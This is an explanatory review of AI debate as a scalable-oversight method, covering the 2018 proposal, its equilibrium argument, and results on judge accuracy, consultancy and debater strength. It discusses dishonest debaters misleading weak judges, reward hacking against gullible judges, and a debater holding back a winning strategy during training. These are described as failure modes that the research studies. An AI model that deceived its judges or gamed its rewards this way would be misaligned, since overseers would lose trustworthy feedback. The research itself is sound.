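# How to measure success in AI debate: judge accuracy or the incentive to be honest

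## How AI debate works and what its experiments measure

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a strong model argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea when language models could not yet argue well. Researchers have since run debates between people, between models prompted to argue, and most recently between models trained on debate outcomes. They still disagree about what result would show that debate works.

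### The supervision problem

Developers shape much of a chat model's behaviour by reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works as long as the scorers can tell good answers from bad ones. If they can't, training produces a model that merely sounds truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

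Researchers call the task of supplying accurate feedback past that point scalable oversight. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target as feedback as good as a human would give if they understood all the reasons behind an output and could reflect on it without limit. Its example is a person trying to grade a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Irving and his co-authors had used the same game to explain debate. A novice can't grade the move, but a second copy of the program can play a countermove, and the two copies can play on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score.

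### The 2018 game

Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides who won, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge has seen only this one line of argument, not everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. The hope is that two strong opponents will have steered it to the consideration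 that decides the question.

The order of speaking can favour one side, so Irving and colleagues also suggested simultaneous statements, where each debater sees only the earlier rounds. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later compared sequential and simultaneous debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy.

The whole proposal rests on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between honesty and lying. When exactly one of them lies, the judge sides with the honest one 80% of the time; otherwise the result is a coin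 toss. Alice's chance of winning is then:

| | Bob is honest | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 50% | 80% |
| Alice lies | 20% | 50% |

If both debaters lie, either can raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80% by switching to the truth. If both are honest, switching to lying lowers that chance from 50% to 20%, so neither has a reason to switch, and honesty is the equilibrium. If the judge instead picked the liar over an honest debater 60% of the time, the same reasoning would lead both debaters to lie.

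In this toy game, all that matters is whether the judge is right more than half the time. A judge who is right 55% of the time gives the same honest equilibrium as one who is right 95% of the time, which is a large part of why some proponents are not worried when debate improves accuracy only slightly. But the game is too simple, because a real debater can choose among many lies and can lie on some questions and not on others. An average accuracy of 80% does not keep debaters honest if one kind of lie wins 60% of the time.

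Irving and colleagues support their hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Let H be a judge that can check simple statements quickly but can settle only easy questions alone. With one adviser, H can settle any question *q* whose answer has a short checkable proof. This is written ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some statement x convinces H. Adding an opponent gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening statement x convinces H whatever the reply y. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

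For example, suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below some very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice loses if her total was false, even though the judge tests only that one number.

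Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, and it lets the honest debater compute for an exponential number of steps, which limits how well it applies to real systems. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many.

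The 2018 experiment used images because debate in natural language was not yet feasible. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge. One named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge, an image classifier trained on small random sets of pixels, then chose between the two digits. The liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any of them worked, so the results account for a liar who picks the best lie. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater's six-pixel win rate fell to 74.4%.

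The 88.9% is both the judge's accuracy and the rate at which the honest debater wins. These are always equal when one debater argues for the true answer, the other argues for a false one, and the judge must choose between them. In other set-ups they can differ.

The debaters in that test were a search procedure with full access to the judge, which approximates very strong play. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that training would bring a neural network to that level. In one possible failure they describe, both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they never encounter any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets conditions to address these worries. Honesty must be the best strategy at equilibrium for debaters with realistic computing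 limits, and the developer needs evidence that training has come close to the equilibrium, with no debater holding back a winning strategy to keep training from reinforcing it.

### Helping a judge, or producing rewards

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two possible uses of a scheme like debate. It might catch a model's false statements while the model is in use, or it might serve as a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy.

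When a judge uses debate to make a decision, the useful output is the verdict. For example, an engineer might run a debate about whether a wiring plan is safe and act on the verdict, so a wrong one could leave a building with unsafe wiring. The obvious measure of success is the share of correct verdicts, compared with the share the engineer would get right without the debate.

When debate is used for training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward that adjusts the model's weights, and nobody acts on the verdict itself. Irving and colleagues intended debate for this use, and they note that after training the model can answer without a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example in which one model plays both roles. As Alice it solves a maths problem, and as Bob it criticises the solution. A weaker judge, which is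 not trained during the run, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25, and both rewards update the same model.

Judge accuracy measured before training can mislead. A noisy judge might be right only 60% of the time, with random errors. True answers then earn 0.6 on average and false ones 0.4, and over many thousands of debates that gap pushes the model towards true answers. A gullible judge might be right 90% of the time but accept any answer that ends with an assurance that the author has double-checked it. Few answers end that way at first, but training will reinforce the trick because it earns reward, and the judge's accuracy will collapse. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the reward keeps rising while the work gets worse. A test before training would have ranked the gullible judge far above the noisy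 one.

Two judges with the same accuracy can train a model quite differently, depending on which errors they make. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a judge who accepts a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while a judge who rejects a right one only withholds a reward.

In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that experiments so far had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, but the aim was to train models to become more accurate. The research group Arcadia Alignment takes the same view in its 2026 work, where the final metric is the accuracy of the model that proposes answers, not necessarily the judge's accuracy.

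Anyone who wants to use debate for training still has to consider the judge. Buhl and colleagues assume, among other things, that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the kinds of questions they actually judge.

### The standard experiment

Training two debaters takes a lot of compute, so most published experiments are inference-only, meaning researchers prompt existing models to debate without training them on the outcome. Kenton and colleagues describe their 2024 experiments as a proxy for training, since in theory debate leads to accurate supervision only after training has converged.

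Most studies use much the same design. The experimenter takes a question with a known answer and pairs the right answer with a wrong one. A strong model gets two nearly identical prompts, one for each side, and writes arguments for a few rounds, often three. It may reason privately first, but the judge, a weaker model or a person, sees only the arguments and then picks an answer. The experimenter checks that choice against the known answer and repeats the debate with hundreds of questions.

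Some details of debate experiments guard against biases in the judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that model judges favour longer arguments and one position on the page. They therefore capped each debater at 150 words a round and had each debate judged twice, with the order swapped the second time.

To test supervision, an experiment also needs a judge who knows less or is less able than the debaters. Few AI systems outperformed people in 2018, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information instead of relying on greater ability. In this setup, called information asymmetry, the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot see. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories of about 6,000 tokens (word fragments) and let debaters reveal short passages, which the software verified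 as exact quotes. On average, a round of debate could reveal at most 1.8% of the story.

Access to a passage the judge cannot see is one kind of advantage, and perhaps not the one that matters. "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Irving asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. A debater whose advantage is better reasoning cannot simply quote the decisive passage. For that reason, Kenton and colleagues in 2024 added questions in mathematics, logic and science, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model.

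An invented example shows how the protocols differ. A short story ends in a shipwreck, and the question is why the lighthouse keeper let the lamp go out. The right answer is that the oil had run out, and the wrong one is that the keeper wanted the ship to sink. The story mentions both an empty oil drum and an old quarrel between the keeper and the ship's captain.

In direct question answering, the judge sees only the question and the two answers, without the story or help from a stronger model, so it has to guess. Some experiments also let the judge read the whole story, which gives a rough ceiling on what any protocol could achieve.

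In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks the side at random, so half the time the consultant has to argue that the keeper wanted the wreck. It will then quote the quarrel, leave out the drum, and answer evasively if the judge asks about the oil. Michael and colleagues introduced this protocol as a worst case for RLHF, where a model may be misleading its rater with nobody to object.

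In open consultancy the model chooses its own side. It has read the story, so it will usually argue for the oil, and a judge who always agrees with it will usually be right. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant picked the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text. People disagree about how much it proves when debate beats either form of consultancy.

In debate, one model argues for the oil and the other for the quarrel. The judge now hears about the drum whichever side is lying, as long as the honest debater quotes it. In open debate, one debater chooses which answer to argue for, and its opponent argues for the other.

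Newer experiments often drop the two answer options. In a proposer-critic debate, one model writes its own answer, a critic responds, and the judge rules only on whether the answer is right. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for getting the judge to reject the answer. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the answer.

Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues gave a probability for each answer. Their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they put on the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they requested. With two possible answers and no extra rounds, a judge who puts 80% on the right answer scores about −0.32, while one who puts 80% on the wrong answer scores about −2.32. Judges get the best expected score by reporting their actual confidence.

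Researchers have taken five measures of success from experiments like these and from the training runs that followed:

- Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the known answer, usually compared with the same judge's score under consultancy or direct question answering.
- The trend is the change in judge accuracy as the debaters get stronger, with strength often expressed as an Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses as in chess.
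- Calibration is the match between the judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right.
- The incentive is the margin by which a debater does better arguing for the true answer than for the false one.
- The trained-model measure is how well the debater itself performs the task after reinforcement learning has rewarded it for winning.

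## Judge accuracy as the test: what debate adds for weak judges

The simplest test of debate is whether it makes the supervisor right more often than methods that use less computation. In the main 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, each of two debaters drafted four versions of its speech in each of three rounds, for a total of 24 drafts before the judge read the debate. Direct question answering takes one call to the judge. If the two methods give equally accurate verdicts, the extra computation is hard to justify.

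The argument also holds when verdicts serve as training rewards. Developers can already produce rewards cheaply without human graders by letting a model grade the answers by itself (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF), and a reward based on debate has to compete with that. Elasky and colleagues treat accuracy as a prerequisite. The safety arguments for debate assume a reward signal that developers can trust, and a theory of why honesty ought to win doesn't help much if the judge keeps siding with the wrong answer. So it makes sense to ask first whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal than simpler set-ups do, on questions with checkable answers. Researchers can test this without training a model or proving anything about equilibria.

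An even simpler method is to accept the stronger model's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight protocol, and they argue that such protocols should have to beat plain deference to the model. That can be hard to do. In the 2024 experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the right answer on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, so a judge who always deferred to it would have scored 84%. But such a judge would never catch the model's mistakes, which is a supervisor's job.

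### Early results with people

The first results with language were null. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. People who knew the passage wrote a convincing case for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Other people, who had not read the whole passage, saw both cases before choosing an answer, but the arguments did not make them more accurate.

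In a single-turn debate, nobody gets to answer a misleading argument, so Parrish and colleagues added a second round for counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges again did about as well with the arguments as without them, and the group concluded that debate was not a helpful format for questions of this kind.

A year later Michael and colleagues found that debate did help judges on questions from the same collection of stories, when the debaters were skilled humans and the judges could ask for more rounds. It did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. The studies differ in several ways, so they can't show whether the longer format or the better debaters made the difference. They do show that debate can help with some debaters even if it fails with others, and proponents have relied on that point ever since.

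### Nine tasks and four judges

In all of these studies, the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks, using nine sets of 128 questions each and about five million calls to language models.

Three of the nine sets had a text hidden from the judge. These were QuALITY, the collection of long stories used in the earlier work; BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the answer. Five sets were "closed", meaning that the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These were GPQA without the explanation, MMLU (school and college exam questions), GSM8K (grade-school maths), PrOntoQA (synthetic logic puzzles), and TruthfulQA (questions chosen to get models to repeat popular falsehoods). The ninth,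 MMMU, had college-level questions with images.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, though the result is less clear on the image task. Kenton and colleagues call that difference significant in their main text but describe it in an appendix as an exception to the low p-values found elsewhere. They give debate's overall advantage little weight because they regard assigned consultancy as a weak baseline.

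The comparison with the same judge answering alone was much less flattering:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden from the judge | Debate against direct answering, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

On the image task, the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant either (p = 0.11).

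The gains in the hidden-text column are real, but they are the least surprising result in the study. A judge answering alone there has to guess because it hasn't seen the article, so almost any reliable information should help. When the experimenters gave the judges the article, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did better than with debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak judge uses information best when it gets it directly.

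Khan and colleagues found that judges did better with the debaters' verified quotes alone than with the quotes and the arguments together. If that result holds, much of debate's benefit on these questions comes from a few checked passages of the story, and the arguing adds little or even gets in the way. That matters for supervising very capable systems, because software can verify that a sentence appears in a story, but there's no equivalent check for a step in expert reasoning.

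So the closed tasks matter more, and only one of the four judges benefited there. Kenton and colleagues argue that we can learn little from two of the judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the protocols, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as strong as the debaters, so it doesn't resemble a weak supervisor overseeing a strong model. They interpret the results for the other two, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, as showing a small benefit or none.

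Setting aside Pro 1.5 seems fair, but setting aside Gemma 7B is harder to justify, because it was the judge furthest behind the debaters and debate is supposed to help when the supervisor is far behind. The best defence is that a judge needs some minimum ability before debate can help. The 2018 theory also assumed a judge who could reliably check simple statements, and if Gemma 7B couldn't do that, no protocol built on arguments would have helped it.

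The one positive result is also weak evidence. If each of four independent comparisons has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is nearly one in five, and p = 0.037 would not be significant after a strict correction for that. But the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points. The five closed tasks supplied 640 questions, and for a judge who is right about 70% of the time, sampling error on that many questions is around three and a half points in either direction.

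Kenton and colleagues would have counted it as strong positive evidence if debate had been "significantly stronger than the QA without article baseline", and even matched or beaten a judge who had read the article. They write that they saw neither. This slightly understates their hidden-text results, where three of four judges did better with debate than alone, but it's a fair description of the closed tasks.

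Researchers who repeated the comparison on grade-school maths alone found similar results. They generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions to set against the right ones. They then held single-round debates among seven models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used four judges. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

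### What changed when the debates got longer or better

Proponents of debate expect rebuttal to expose lies, so more rounds should make judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. One round of simultaneous speeches contains no rebuttals, so the judges did about as well when they were in effect reading two independent essays.

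They also varied how many drafts the debaters wrote. In the main experiments, each debater wrote four drafts of a speech and submitted the one that Gemini Pro 1.5 rated most persuasive. This technique, called best-of-N sampling, roughly approximates training, since both push debaters towards speeches that win. Cutting the drafts from four to one did not substantially lower the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this result and the one about rounds mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, though they suggest that trained debaters might learn to make better use of the later rounds.

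Giving the judge six worked examples of judging also made no significant difference. Letting it reason step by step before its verdict either had no significant effect or made its verdicts worse, which surprised the researchers. They guess that a weak judge that reasons for itself ends up ignoring better reasoning from the debaters.

Their study of failures is more revealing than any of these averages. They read 24 debates on closed tasks in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge had failed to act on it. Irving and colleagues built their proposal on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but in these debates refuting the lie was often not enough to win.

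The other twelve mistakes came from TruthfulQA and were messier. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater used a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly. In two more, the judge was inattentive and the dishonest debater steered it towards part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and in the last, it lacked outside information it needed. The sample is small, and the judge was as strong as the debaters, but at least half of the TruthfulQA mistakes were due as much to the questions as to debate.

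### When both debaters can be wrong

In every experiment so far, one debater had the right answer because the experimenter had supplied it. Supervisors of real systems don't have that guarantee, and Elasky and Nakasako removed it in their 2026 experiments. Their debaters wrote and argued for their own answers, and the judge could rule that both were right or that both were wrong.

The experiments paired GPT-5-mini as debater with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B as debater with Qwen3-4B as judge. The tasks came from BigCodeBench+, which asks for code that software tests can check, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from examples. Varying the model family, the task, the number of answers considered (one or two) and the number of drafts per speech (one or four) gave 16 conditions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of them, tied in four,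 and did better in one, by 5.1 points.

This is a tougher comparison than the one in the 2024 study, because the consultant here argued for an answer of its own. But debate also did poorly in a test that didn't involve consultancy. When Elasky and Nakasako deleted all the speeches and showed the judge only the proposed answers, accuracy stayed the same or rose in nearly every condition. On the coding tasks, judges who saw no speeches did significantly better than judges who read debates. Judges still did better than they had alone, but the gain came from seeing a stronger model's answer.

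Debate did the most damage when both debaters were wrong. With two GPT-5-mini answers on the coding tasks, the judge accepted wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy, and 90% after a debate. In rounds where neither solution worked, the judge was right 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% under debate. Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge who sees two confident opponents answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Debate between two proposers changed 21% of the verdicts compared with showing no speeches, and 76% of those changes were for the worse, so debate worsened roughly one verdict in six.

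A supervisor most needs help when all of the system's answers are bad, so this is about the worst place for debate to fail. The two-option experiments could not have found this failure, because one of the two answers was always right and a judge could safely assume so.

Debate beat consultancy in only one comparison, on ARC-AGI with a single answer under discussion. Debate between GPT-5 models trailed consultancy by 72.6% to 78.0% when each speaker wrote one draft, but led by 80.1% to 75.0% when each chose the best of four. Elasky and Nakasako speculate that training might have a similar effect. In the coding experiments, debaters also kept finding faults in the benchmark that consultants had missed. Of its 1,140 original tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing the benchmark raised verdict accuracy by 20 to 25 points, around four times debate's lead in the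 comparison it won. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing a difference of a few points between protocols to debate.

Within months, the same two researchers and Naman Goyal had a more positive result. Elasky and colleagues kept a single proposer, let the critic agree or disagree with its answer, and used newer models and harder problems. They report a score called macro-F1, which averages how well the judge handles correct answers and how well it handles incorrect ones, so that a judge who approves everything scores badly. Five pairs of models took part:

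| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

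These gains are far larger than any in the 2024 closed tasks. In the three pairs where debate helped, most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers, which the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 points less often. The earlier experiments found the opposite. The newer study used different models, problems and format, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they offer a hypothesis for why debate helped some and not others. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs where debate had no effect, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. In a June 2026 update to their post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*,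 Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and described the condition more simply, as a level of capability that the judge has to reach. Gemma 7B's 2024 results would fit that description.

Whether this counts as a success for debate depends on what one calls debate. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from a single independent critique. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that the set-up was closer to "a scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate, and that tests of scalable oversight ought to involve a real opponent. The reply conceded that the protocol was not adversarial. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) move further from adversarial debate. They see a tension in it between persuading the judge and getting at the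 truth, and propose that models resolve their disagreements collaboratively. Debate therefore has to be compared with other ways of using two strong models, as well as with a judge working alone.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

People usually come to an argument with an opinion already. Michael and colleagues noted that their judges began each debate without a strong opinion, and that they hadn't tested judges who had one. The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) focus on that case.

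They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten narrower questions on each. For example, someone who believes that no supersonic aircraft has ever existed will tend to accept that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, though it actually restricted an existing market. About half the judges began with a true general belief of this kind and half with a false one. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended them, and chose again. Comparing each judge's answers before and after the debate replaces a separate group answering alone.

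With debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate result is probably the best accuracy result for debate with people, and the setting is closer to real supervision than the hidden-story experiments because the debaters had no secret text.

This result needs some care, though. Judges started with accuracy below 50%, partly because so many held a false belief by design, and they were still right less than 60% of the time after reading the debate. The two groups also started about ten percentage points apart, which makes their changes hard to compare. The debate group's final accuracy was about nine points higher, but the five experiments had 507 participants in total, or about a hundred each, and a nine-point gap between two groups of that size could well be chance.

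Carro and colleagues also asked whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight. Accuracy on these rose from 50.56% to 58.43%. They describe this as the benefit transferring, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of transfer. Groups of judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028) when several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted.

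The same debates helped model judges much less than human judges. With no particular belief induced beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). In most settings the models did not improve as people did, and larger panels of model judges did not help significantly. Carro and colleagues take this as a warning against replacing human supervisors with weaker models.

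Part of this has a less worrying explanation. Both models were right about 85% of the time before they read anything, so they had little left to learn from the debate and many correct answers that a clever argument could change. Gemini Pro 1.5 was in a similar position on the closed tasks in 2024, and it also got worse. When a judge already knows most of the answers, its accuracy mainly measures how well it resists bad arguments.

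### Two reasons for optimism, and what happened to them

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate in 2024 despite their own results, for two reasons. They had not trained any debaters, although debate is mainly meant as a training method. They also suspected that the judges' fine-tuning favoured answering questions directly. Developers choose fine-tuning methods partly by how models score on question-answering benchmarks, and users mostly ask questions too, whereas few models have had much practice at judging debates.

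The lack of training turned out to matter. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Two years later, Kenton and colleagues trained a model with debate under a deliberately weakened judge. Adding a third turn, in which Alice answers Bob's criticism, raised the trained model's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the standard judge and two turns. Their earlier finding that extra turns don't help did not carry over to training with a weak judge, as they had suspected it might not.

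The lack of training could also have made debate look better than it is. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their debaters had already been through RLHF that rewarded honesty, which may have made them poor liars. Carro and colleagues had the same worry about Claude Opus 4.5. They required each debater to keep to one consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. A debater trained only to win would not be reluctant to lie, and judges might then do worse than in any of these experiments.

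The evidence on the judges' fine-tuning is indirect. Human judges have had no such training, and in Carro and colleagues' experiments they gained from debate where most model judges did not. Elasky and colleagues saw the judge check less when a critic joined the transcript, which also looks like the behavior of a model that hasn't learned how to use a debate. But the human judges also started out knowing much less than the strongest models, and Elasky and colleagues explain the drop in checking by the judge's ability as well as its habits. Kenton and colleagues had proposed testing this more directly by fine-tuning judges a little on judging debates and then comparing them with direct answering again. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues did that, but Elasky and Nakasako listed judge training among their next steps, arguing that training better debaters may achieve little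 until the judge can tell a convincing argument from a correct one.

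## The trend as the test: whether accuracy rises with debater strength

Weak debaters could account for many of these disappointing results. Researchers have mostly tested debate with models that argue poorly, not with the very capable systems it is meant for. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had picked the wrong answer and found that the most common cause was a poor case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen bad quotes. Many proponents therefore care more about how accuracy changes as debaters improve than about how accurate judges are today.

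Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time with some simpler protocol and 68% with debate, so an experiment run today would favour the simpler protocol. If each new generation of models raises accuracy by three points under debate and lowers it by two under the simpler protocol, debate will lead by three points after one generation and by eight after two.

Arnesen and colleagues write in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judge accuracy rises with debater strength only if models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at arguing in general.

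A rising trend would also let developers improve accuracy on questions whose answers nobody can check. If judges become more accurate as debaters get better at winning, developers can improve accuracy by rewarding wins, which they can always observe.

### How researchers measure a debater's strength

The usual measure comes from chess. Researchers hold a tournament in which different debaters argue against each other, known as cross-play, and convert the results into Elo ratings. If debaters A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the formula predicts that A will win this share of their debates:

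1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of debates, 200 means 76%, and 400 means 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so Khan and colleagues set one debater, Claude 2.1, to zero. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues divided the rating difference by 500 instead of 400, so a 100-point lead there means winning 61%, and points from the two studies are not directly comparable.

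Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides. If debater A beats debater B 88% of the time with the easier answer and 40% of the time with the harder one, A's average win rate is 64%, which makes A 100 Elo points stronger than B.

Researchers then measure judge accuracy in self-play, where each debater argues against a copy of itself. Khan and colleagues used different questions for the two steps, 291 for the tournament and 400 for self-play. The trend is the slope of judge accuracy against the debaters' tournament ratings.

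Measuring whether accuracy rises with debater strength requires many debaters of different strengths, but the number of models is limited. Best-of-N sampling can make several debaters from one model, since a debater that chooses from more drafts is usually stronger. Khan and colleagues used it to make 20 debaters from four models, and some of these debaters also revised their speeches after reading criticism.

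Best-of-N is a weak substitute for training because picking the best of 16 drafts mostly finds things the model already writes fairly often, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common. GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness also levelled off after 16 drafts, although this may be because the 32-draft version used a different sampling setting.

Elo ratings also depend on the judge. For example, the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were biased towards long arguments, so debaters got higher ratings when they wrote more. In the grade-school maths experiment, the GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the larger Llama 2 model. A rating therefore measures how well a debater persuades a particular judge, which may have little to do with how well it reasons.

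### Four experiments with hidden stories

The earliest of these experiments found no clear trend. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to debate stories from QuALITY. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing its opponent's. The reward was zero-sum and based on the judge's preference for one answer over the other.

The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training and with best-of-N sampling, and the two gains were additive. But judge accuracy did not clearly rise with the ratings. Radhakrishnan was reluctant to treat this as evidence against debate and thought the models' limited ability was the more likely reason.

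Training the judge on debates with known answers raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained on the same questions without the debates stayed at about 67%.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues found the rise in judge accuracy that Radhakrishnan had looked for. Across their 20 debaters, accuracy correlated strongly with Elo rating. Among the strongest debaters was GPT-4-Turbo choosing the best of 16 drafts. With debaters this strong, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it answered alone, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% alone. The trend also held for weaker judges, though they were less accurate at every level of debater strength.

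In assigned consultancy, judge accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive. Part of this fall is expected because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 80% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. The judge is then right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, or 70% overall. If optimisation raises the consultant's success rates to 95% and 75%, the judge's accuracy drops to 60%. If the consultant always succeeded, it would be 50%. In debate, a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent, so persuasiveness alone doesn't push accuracy towards 50%.

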